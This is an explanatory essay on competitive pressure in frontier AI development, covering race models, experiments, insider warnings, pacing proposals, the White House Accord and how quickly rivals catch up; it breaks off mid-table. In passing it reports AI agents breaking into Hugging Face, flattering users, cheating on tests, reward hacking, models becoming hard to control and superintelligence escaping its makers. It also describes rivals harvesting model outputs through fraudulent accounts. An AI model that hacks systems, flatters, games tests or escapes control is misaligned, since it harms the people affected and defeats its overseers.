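A new method has displaced the dominant one before. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered a neural network in ImageNet, a competition to identify objects in photographs. They trained it on two graphics cards made for video games. Its error rate was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the next-best team, and within a few years most of the field had switched to neural networks.

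But their rivals were not spending much on computing either. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train frontier models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. A small project can't afford to keep up with that growth, so it would have to make up the difference with better algorithms.

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms had halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At that rate, a project with $500,000 would need nearly seven years to match a frontier model that costs $500 million, because closing a thousandfold gap takes about ten halvings. Cheaper chips would shorten the wait, but the frontier developers would benefit from both improvements too and would be far ahead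 by then.

Small projects may not get the full benefit. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the measured progress came from changes that help large models much more than small ones, and that efficiency at small scale had improved far more slowly.

DeepSeek is the usual example of a cheap challenger. It reported that the final training of its V3 model in 2024 took 2.788 million chip-hours, which would cost about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. That figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and a wealthy hedge fund backed the company. DeepSeek also used the mainstream method, and it came close to the leaders without passing them. Distillation, which copies a stronger model, is even cheaper, but a developer who uses it needs something else to get ahead of that model.

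AI-assisted research could favour either small teams or the leading developers. A small team can rent a frontier model and have it write code, read papers and suggest experiments, work that once needed a large staff. But the leading developers use the same tools on a far larger scale, and sometimes have better ones that they haven't released. If AI makes ideas plentiful, computing power to test them will be the scarce resource, which favours the largest companies.

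A small project could still overtake if it found a method so much more efficient that the gap in computing hardly mattered. It could use chips that other companies had already built, perhaps by renting them. It would also have to keep the discovery secret while it scaled up. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built its first GPT model on it the following year.

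Any one project's chance of doing this is tiny, but there are many projects. If 1,000 small teams each had a 1 in 10,000 chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 10%, though nobody knows the real figures. A team on course to succeed would also probably attract investors or a buyer before it had built anything dangerous, so it might no longer be small by the time it finished. Its work might still be improvised, since funding can grow faster than testing and review.

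Money can also bring a newcomer to the frontier without a new method. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023. The next year it built a data centre with 100,000 advanced chips in about four months, and by 2025 its models were competing with the leaders'. Its safety work lagged far behind, as its failing grade from the Future of Life Institute suggests. The first improvised system is thus much more likely to come from a company that can afford a frontier model but takes too little care than from a hobbyist with an unusual idea.

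## Does competition make careful developers cut corners?

A developer with enough money, staff and knowledge to work carefully may still release a system too early because it expects a rival to release one first. If each competitor lowers its standards because the others might, the result is a race to the bottom. This would be especially worrying in AI because the companies that do the most safety work, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, also compete most directly to build the most capable models.

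### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model of an AI race. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, *c*, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and *µ*. The team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c − s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

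Winning safely is worth 1 to a team and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's success is worth *1 − e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, *ε*, raises its chance of winning by *ε/µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s·e*. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by *ε* if the team wins, which happens with probability *1/n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

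s·e/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(e·n)

For two bitter rivals (*n* = 2, *e* = 1) with *µ* = 1.5, safety settles at 0.75, leaving a 25% chance of disaster. If both teams started at 0.9, either could cut its safety by 0.01 and gain about 0.006 from the better chance of winning, while losing 0.005 from the extra risk. Both would keep cutting until they reached 0.75.

Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing more makes the teams behave worse. Safety can't exceed 1 in any of these formulas:

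| What each team knows | Safety of the winning team |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(e·n) |
| Only its own capability, x | x/(e·n − e + 1) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e, where Δ is the gap between the top two teams |

Suppose the two rivals have capabilities of 1.2 and 0.9. If each knows only its own capability, the stronger team wins with a safety level of 0.6. If both know both capabilities, the stronger team can maintain a safety level of only 0.3, because at any higher level its rival could abandon most precautions and overtake it.

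Averaging over all the capabilities the teams might have gives the overall chance of disaster, again with *µ* = 1.5:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Three teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own | 50% | 62.5% | 33% |
| Everyone's | 52% | 63% | 30% |

Adding a third team raises the risk of disaster in every row, while reducing enmity lowers it. Adding teams can occasionally lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. With *µ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because the best of five teams is rarely weak enough to need to take risks.

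Frontier developers publish test scores, so they know roughly where their rivals stand. That puts them closest to the bottom row, where a narrow gap is dangerous. But frontier models depend so heavily on chips and money that skipping a safety test may gain a developer little, which corresponds to a high *µ* and a lower risk.

The model also counts every precaution as a delay. Some precautions take almost no time, such as inspecting 100 training episodes for exposed reasoning, and finding a fault early can save time. The incentive to cut corners is strongest for precautions that cause long delays, such as holding back a finished AI model for months.

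### Racing at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a company's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety makes a catastrophe less likely. When more companies compete, each devotes a larger share to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

If the market grows beyond a critical size, companies keep racing even though they expect building AGI to do them more harm than good. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

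For example, suppose safe AGI is worth 4 to the winner, a catastrophe is worth −10 to every company, and any company's AGI has a 40% chance of causing one. Winning is then worth −1.6 on average (0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 10), but letting a rival win is worth −4. Each company would prefer that nobody built AGI, but would rather build it than let a rival do so.

In the model, giving every company more resources always brings AGI sooner. In a market below the critical size, companies also spend enough of the extra on safety to make a catastrophe less likely, but above that size the extra resources make one more likely. Limiting developers' chips could therefore increase the risk in a small market. The model doesn't establish whether the real industry is above or below the critical size, since that depends on how valuable and how dangerous AGI would be.

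### Releasing first or letting a rival go first

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) considers two companies that could release an AI system now or test it for longer. It finds that early release is more tempting when the two systems are similar.

A simplified case shows why. Suppose each system has a 30% chance of being unsafe, and further testing would certainly reveal any danger. A company that releases alone now earns 1 if its system is safe and pays 2.8 in liability if it is not, for an average loss of 0.14. Two companies deciding together would wait.

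But suppose the company that releases first keeps 75% of the later market, instead of the 50% it would have if both waited. The extra 25% matters only if the rival's system is safe too, because otherwise the company would have the whole market anyway.

| | Both systems share any flaw | Flaws are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that both are safe | 70% | 49% |
| Average value of the extra market share | 0.175 | 0.1225 |
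| Average loss from releasing now | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Net result of releasing first | +0.035 | −0.0175 |

The companies would therefore race only if their systems were similar. If one method dominates AI, systems share flaws, and their developers may also have more reason to release them early.

Similarity can also make companies wait. If their own tests are poor, each can learn a lot by watching the other release a similar system, so both may hold back and hope the other goes first. Choi and colleagues find that companies tend to shift from racing to waiting for each other as the chance of an unsafe system rises. When the chance is high enough, neither releases early, whether they compete or cooperate, though they may still release later if their tests find no danger. In some cases two outcomes are possible, and both companies release early only because each expects the other to.

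They also calculate how much of the harm a company should pay for. Full liability would make the company too cautious, because it would bear all the harm but receive only part of the benefit. If customers gain as much from a safe system as the company earns, the company should be liable for half the harm. This gives the companies the right incentive as a group, but each may still want to release before the other.

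Choi and colleagues assume that a company can withdraw an unsafe system and stop the harm. OpenAI did this when it replaced an update that made GPT-4o flatter users. A company couldn't withdraw published weights or a system that had escaped its control, so waiting to see what happens to a rival would be much more dangerous in those cases.

### How much slower would developers go together?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much competition speeds up the "takeoff period", the time from the first AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers choose how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. A catastrophe at any of them would ruin all three, but they also compete for a commercial prize that a developer is more likely to win by arriving early.

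In Gan's main scenario, racing developers spend 50% of their computing power on this research and finish in 18 months. A common rule that maximised their combined payoff would limit them to 0.06%, and they would finish in 69 months.

The difference depends on how much safety a month of delay must buy before a developer accepts it. A racing developer delays only if

V ≥ N·r + κ(N − 1)π

Here *V* is the reduction in accumulated hazard from one more month, on a scale where 0.12 means about an 11% chance of catastrophe. *N* is the number of developers, and *r* is the monthly loss from receiving the benefits later. *κ* measures how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of what the developers stand to gain. With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25%, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5, the right-hand side is about 8.3%. Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.25% is enough to justify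 waiting another month. The threshold is higher for a developer acting alone because it bears only a third of the extra hazard it creates and its delay helps its rivals win, whereas nobody falls behind if all three wait together.

Research can continue with so little of the computing power because Gan assumes that the total doubles every six months. The length of the takeoff period in months, *T*, depends on the percentage spent on research, *x*:

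2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50/x) × (2^1.5 − 1)

Spending 50% gives 18 months and 0.06% gives 69.

Gan assumed the 18 months, taking them and a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and then adjusted *κ* until racing developers chose to spend 50%. The model produces the 69 months only because its researchers learn more about safety as time passes, and half of that learning continues at the usual rate without any dedicated computing power. If researchers learned nothing from the extra time, delay would only expose people to dangerous systems for longer, and even a common rule would not slow development.

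| Case | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five developers racing | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three developers racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Two developers racing | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, with no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

The pattern holds under several other assumptions. If developers would take 36 months when racing, a common rule extends this to 84 months. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a common rule cuts it to 3.8%. But the model can't explain developers spending 50% on research if they would finish in less than about 13 months.

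Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that rivals should slow down if a company convincingly commits to caution. Gan is less hopeful about one company acting alone. In Gan's model, when one developer cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, but a rule that binds everyone would lower it about four times as much.

Gan also finds that developers would slow to the common pace if they all published every advance immediately, since none could get ahead. Armstrong and colleagues find that information increases the danger, but the teams in their model learn who is ahead without learning how to catch up. In practice, developers would keep some advances private or publish them late, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published.

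Other models, including one in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) and one from the research organisation RAND, also suggest that fear of coming second speeds up development. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they rest on similar assumptions about the rewards of being first and the disadvantages of caution.

### What people do in a simulated race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online to play a racing game in pairs. In each round, players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more right away. After the fifth round, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front when the game ended won a prize of 100 units.

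A winner who had chosen Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything. The researchers set the maximum chance of this for the game at 10%, 60% or 90%, and multiplied it by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 90%, a winner who chose Unsafe in three of nine rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely with a maximum of 90% than with 60%. They also predicted that people who were generally willing to take risks, measured by a separate task, would choose Unsafe more often. Neither prediction held in the main analysis of 338 participants.

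The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that the best predictor of a player's choice was what the opponent had just done. For a player who was level with the opponent and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one in front was less likely to switch to Unsafe, but the difference was barely statistically significant in one analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). When a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimate was in the opposite direction. Researchers found this pattern after seeing the data, and some patterns found that way are due to chance, so a new experiment is needed to confirm it.

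Players also bore the whole risk of their own unsafe choices, whereas an AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people outside the company. Real companies may therefore have less reason to be careful than these players did. But they also have to consider regulators, staff and their reputations, which were not part of the game.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Opus 5 33%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 83%, compared with 56% for human players. The human players also varied much more in how they played than most of the models did.

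These rates may not reflect deliberate strategies. In a separate check, a small Qwen model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. Small changes in the instructions also affected the results. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano took more risks when last than when leading, but it took more risks when leading if the instructions gave it the personality of a risk-taking executive. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about how companies behave, but it is a good reason to test how a language model responds to different instructions before letting it make decisions about a real race.

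### Testing time and the pace of releases

Companies sometimes give testers less time. The Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) reported that OpenAI gave some testers less than a week to examine its o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who tested GPT-4 said testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Automation helps most with dangers that testers already know how to measure, but testers still need time to discover new ones.

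Releases have also come quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, planned to release a successor before the end of the month, cancelled it, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Testers can begin before a model is finished, so these dates don't show how long testing lasted. But a company on this schedule could not spend six months testing each model after releasing the previous one.

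The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to relax its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic has also loosened its promise to pause.

Anthropic's rush to create practice environments before staff could check them is probably the clearest case of a developer working too fast to be careful. Outsiders can't tell how much of that haste was due to rivals. A company without competitors might also hurry, to earn money sooner or because its staff were excited about the work.

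Companies have also taken some precautions that slowed them down, despite competition. Besides cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of a recent model to strengthen security.

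Competition can encourage some kinds of safety work, much as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that competition should lead companies to invest heavily in preventing many types of accident, because a product's safety is often hard to separate from its quality. OpenAI and Anthropic compete fiercely, and their newest models cheated least in Gray Swan's tests.

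The same paper argues that companies neglect research on preventing rare catastrophes. Customers can't see how much of this research a company does, and the research may never affect the product they use. A developer under pressure could therefore improve its agents' everyday behaviour while cutting the investigations most likely to reveal a hidden danger.

### Warnings from inside the companies

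In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic that week, accusing both companies of racing irresponsibly towards AI that improves itself. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported Coxon's warning. Axios quotes him as saying that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

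Axios followed this in November with a report citing more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some employees feared that executives would put profits before safety. Some wanted their companies to stop training new models, while others thought they could fix the problems. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* adds that people described tests in which controlling the models had become difficult or impossible.

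The companies replied that they were willing to slow down. OpenAI said new safety requirements could delay its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even when this was costly. Anthropic also pointed out that keeping a model in-house does not make it safe. A company that delays a release but uses the model to build a stronger one may lose sales without slowing the race much.

Pachocki and Hubinger are credible because they know the work well and criticized their own industry under their own names. The anonymous accounts are harder to judge. Worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter than satisfied ones, so two dozen people can't show what most staff think. The warnings are good evidence that some insiders believe development is moving too fast, but weaker evidence that competition is the cause, even though Coxon blamed it directly.

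### Proposals to slow everyone down

A careful company that gains little by slowing down alone has a reason to ask for rules that bind its rivals. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026) quotes him as saying that this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

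In November, Amodei made more detailed proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait is meant to address a feedback loop that worries many insiders, in which each model speeds up work on its successor.

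Freedom Bunker reports that on 22 November Pachocki called for industry-wide limits that developers could pass only if they understood how their models behave. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the idea. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman then proposed that developers agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. To pass each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. They suggested basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which was Pachocki's idea. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also thought the limits would push developers towards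 more reinforcement learning. If he is right, the limits could encourage the kind of training that produces reward hacking.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes rules to benefit itself. Established companies can afford assessments and evaluators more easily than new ones, so heavy requirements could protect them from competition. Bueno de Mesquita suggests in UChicago News that companies may instead want common rules because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. A company could have both motives, and either would lead it to support similar laws.

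The details of a rule are therefore better evidence than the speeches in favour of it. A waiting period that applies only to the most capable models mainly restricts the leading developers, while a licence that every small developer must buy mainly protects those leaders. A company's lobbying is also evidence. Axios reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states. If he is right, OpenAI publicly supported restraint but opposed some rules that would have applied to it.

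Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause because China would not stop. His objection is serious for any rule that binds only American companies, and Gan's estimate of 69 months leaves out foreign developers. But it supports an international agreement as much as it supports racing. Such an agreement would need reliable checks, because a developer that broke the rule secretly would gain even more when all its rivals obeyed.

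### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the text, which commits each company to four layers of control:

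- **Internal controls** that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways"
- **An internal team** that checks whether these controls work and makes sure the company fixes any problems
- **An outside auditor or evaluator** that makes its own assessment of the controls
- **An independent committee of the board** that oversees the work and receives the reports.

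The companies also agreed to meet to set standards and share good practice. The text says it may later make sense to turn the commitments into law.

These commitments address known weaknesses. The wording about hacking fits the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic earlier in the year. Many companies' written frameworks lacked internal auditing, and outside experts found no sign of a meaningful safety team at xAI. If xAI carried out all four commitments, its process would change far more than Anthropic's would.

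But the Accord leaves each company to decide what counts as adequate. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord creates no common auditor and specifies no single testing method. Gan adds that it has no penalties and does not require companies to publish their audit results. An auditor could find a serious fault without customers, rivals or the public learning about it.

The Accord also sets no limit on speed, so a company can follow every commitment and still train its next model as fast as it can. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

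In Gan's model, extra safety work would help, but less than it could. If every developer raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. Part of the benefit would be lost because developers who felt safer would increase the share used for research from 50% to 75%. If they also followed a common rule on speed, the chance would be about 4%. These figures depend on Gan's scenario, and the model doesn't measure how well audits work. An audit that stopped a dangerous release could achieve more than the extra safety work alone, but the Accord does not require a company to wait for the auditor's approval.

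## How much is gained by being first, and does a lead buy safety?

A developer that is far enough ahead can spend months on safety and still finish first, without an agreement or a law to hold its rivals back. But if it believes finishing first is worth a great deal, it may be unwilling to give up any of its lead.

### Three kinds of advantage

People who talk about winning the AI race may mean a market position, faster progress or a decisive strategic advantage.

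The first company to offer a useful ability gains a market position. Customers build its product into their work and may find switching troublesome, and their payments buy chips for the next model. This advantage lasts longest with network effects, where each new user makes the product more useful to the others, as on a social network. In their Lawfare essay *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) see few such effects in AI. Many users treat models as interchangeable and choose by cost, speed or reliability, although Arbel and Tokson accept that companies might still find ways to keep their customers.

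Using a good model to build the next one speeds up progress, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The developer that has the better model first therefore also improves faster, even if it releases nothing. In November 2026 METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

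A decisive strategic advantage is enough power to overcome everyone else. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how a country might get it. If AI improved itself very quickly, one country could have a superintelligence while its rivals were still well short of one. That country might then find an enemy's nuclear submarines or build a working missile defence, leaving the enemy unable to retaliate. Some scholars the paper cites doubt this, because simpler countermeasures might defeat even a superintelligence, or spies might steal the technology. The paper also warns that the superintelligence could escape its makers' control and take the advantage for itself.

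### How long rivals take to catch up

The best figures on leads come from Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into a single capability score. It finds the best open-weight model at a given time and checks how long ago a closed model (one whose weights are secret) first scored as well. Epoch AI estimated this lag at three months, or about 7 points, in October 2025, and at four months, or 8 points, from January to May 2026.

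Open models are further behind in hacking. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best of them, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. In the summer, the UK AI Security Institute had estimated a lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

Chinese models trail the American frontier by an average of about seven months, according to an Epoch AI figure cited in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei puts the gap at six to 12 months and says the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

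| Comparison | Lag | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight behind closed, October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight behind closed, January–May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight behind closed, hacking, summer 2026 | 4–7 months | UK AI Security Institute |
| Open-weight behind closed, hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| Chinese behind American | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
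| Chinese behind American | 6–12 months | Amodei |
| Leading American companies behind each other | A few months | Amodei |

These lags measure past progress and may not predict how long a follower will need to reach today's frontier. In June 2026 Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates that GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. By June the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had scored 60. Open models would reach 60 in another 3.4 months only if they gained those nine points as fast as the closed models had. If the leaders are speeding up, a lag measured this way can stay short while the difference in ability grows.

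First place changes often. Arbel and Tokson wrote in May that companies swap places on the leaderboards every month, though they gave no count. On Epoch AI's scale, OpenAI went from nearly six months behind the frontier's trend in September 2024 to more than a month ahead of it that December. A company may need only a point or two to take first place on a leaderboard, so frequent changes suggest that the top companies are close together, but not that a company with a large lead would lose it within a month.

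All these measurements depend on models that outsiders can test. ChinaTalk points out that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies seem to release theirs quickly. It therefore adds about two months to the American lead, for a total of roughly nine. The part of the lead that comes from unreleased models may be growing. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security work can keep up. If the pause lasts, rivals will appear to catch up with Anthropic even if its unreleased models are still just as far ahead.

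### What copying does to a lead

A follower can narrow the gap by distillation, which means training its own model on the leader's outputs. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. ChinaTalk reports that MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of these and focused on programming by agents. Anthropic attributes a later campaign of 151 million exchanges to Alibaba.

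The think tank IFP estimates that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which by itself should put them about 13 months ahead. It estimates that distillation lets the Chinese companies make up 6.5 of those months, leaving a lead close to the seven months Epoch AI measured. The estimate fits less well if the real lead is nine months, because distillation would then account for only about four. IFP also had little direct evidence, mainly DeepSeek's own distillation experiments.

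Distillation is only one way of following closely. ChinaTalk prefers the term "drafting", from cycling, where a rider behind the leader meets less wind. A follower can wait a few months and buy the same training data and practice environments much more cheaply, read about techniques that worked, or steal secrets. Sometimes a follower only needs to know that something is possible. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it revealed little about how it had built the model, but the release showed that the approach worked on a large scale. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later.

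Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to defend themselves by hiding their models' full reasoning and trying to detect people who harvest it. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut the data reaching distillers by 90–99%. But resellers still offer access to Claude in China, and researchers have trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Hiding the reasoning also gives little protection in programming, because customers have to see the code and the agent's actions, and a follower can run tests to find which solutions are worth copying.

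A leader may lose less by slowing down than people expect, because followers depend on its models. If American companies held each new model back for six more months while continuing their research, Chinese companies would have six months' less progress to copy. ChinaTalk therefore expects the real gap to stay about the same or even widen.

Limits on computing power would shorten the lead more, but not in proportion. If a 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months and each doubling contributes equally, one doubling is worth about 3.3 months. American companies that gave up half their computing power would keep a lead of almost ten months without copying, or about five if copying still halved it. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably slow down on its own and stay ahead. This estimate depends heavily on the 13-month figure and on China not finding another source of chips.

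### Is there a finish line?

Arbel and Tokson think the word "race" is misleading because AI has no endpoint like the Moon landing that ended the space race, so a country that is ahead has to keep competing. In their view, a country could make a military lead permanent only by using it to conquer its rival, wreck the rival's ability to do AI research or threaten it with annihilation. They acknowledge that some technological leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down, whereas AI knowledge spreads through papers, products and researchers who change jobs.

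The main counterargument is that AI-driven research will make small leads grow. Suppose two developers follow the same path, with one three months behind the other. Each gains one unit of capability a month until it reaches 12 units, when its model becomes good enough to double the developer's pace.

| Month | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| 13 | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| 14 | 16 | 11 | 5 |
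| 15 | 18 | 12 | 6 |

From month 15 both move at the faster pace, and the gap stays at six, twice what it was originally. The follower still reaches every level three months late. If the pace kept doubling, the gap would too, and three months might eventually be long enough for the leader to do something its rival could not undo.

Arbel and Tokson reply that returns usually diminish. Each improvement in a language model takes a larger increase in computing power than the last, and AI can't overcome a shortage of chips or electricity through better design. They expect followers to catch up soon after their own systems start helping with research. But they wrote in May, and Amodei says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI is helping to build it. METR found roughly a single doubling of pace, which is consistent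 with either view. A doubling would produce a larger gap, as in the table, but not a runaway one.

Past catch-up times are also a poor guide to a period when companies keep their most valuable models in-house, because followers have kept pace partly by learning from what leaders sold to the public. They can't distil a model that a company uses only for its own research, although they can still try to steal it.

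Even a large gap in model scores might not give a country power over others. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a better frontier model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. He adds that if AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of those, it is unclear why anyone should assume its makers would still control it.

Being first seems to bring a modest, temporary advantage in the market and a larger but uncertain one in research. A decisive advantage would require continued acceleration, rivals that could neither copy the leader nor resist it, and a system that obeyed its owner. Obedience depends on safety work, so a developer that skips that work in pursuit of a decisive advantage is less likely to benefit if it gets one.

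### More time or higher stakes

In formal race models, a wide gap makes the leader safer, and Anthropic makes a similar argument about countries. It hopes that democracies will have a "commanding lead" over China by 2028 and so avoid a destabilising neck-and-neck race. Amodei says that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time for alignment. He thinks extra time is more useful now than it would have been in 2023, when models were too weak to show most of the behaviour that worries researchers.

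A leader may also influence its rivals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that the companies then take more interest in those practices. He believes this works best for the company in front. But he admits that a leader also speeds up the whole field, as OpenAI did when it released o1.

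Hoping for a lead can also make people less careful. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, has said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that President Trump opposes slowing down because he thinks the United States must keep its lead over China. Arbel and Tokson worry that such statements create the race they describe, because each country sees the other's spending as a threat and spends more in response. Rendall and his co-authors add that a country might be quicker to use force in a crisis if it feared, even mistakenly, that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage.

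An existing lead helps safety more than an attempt to gain one. But the leader rarely feels secure. An American company that is nine months ahead of China may be only weeks ahead of another American company. If it slowed down for a few months, it could stay ahead of China but lose its lead over the other company.

### Anthropic's promise to delay

Anthropic has made a formal link between its lead and its caution. It had described its earlier safety policy as a commitment not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many people understood this as a promise to pause if necessary. On 24 February 2026 the company replaced it with a new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in which its promises to delay depend on its competitors:

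| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
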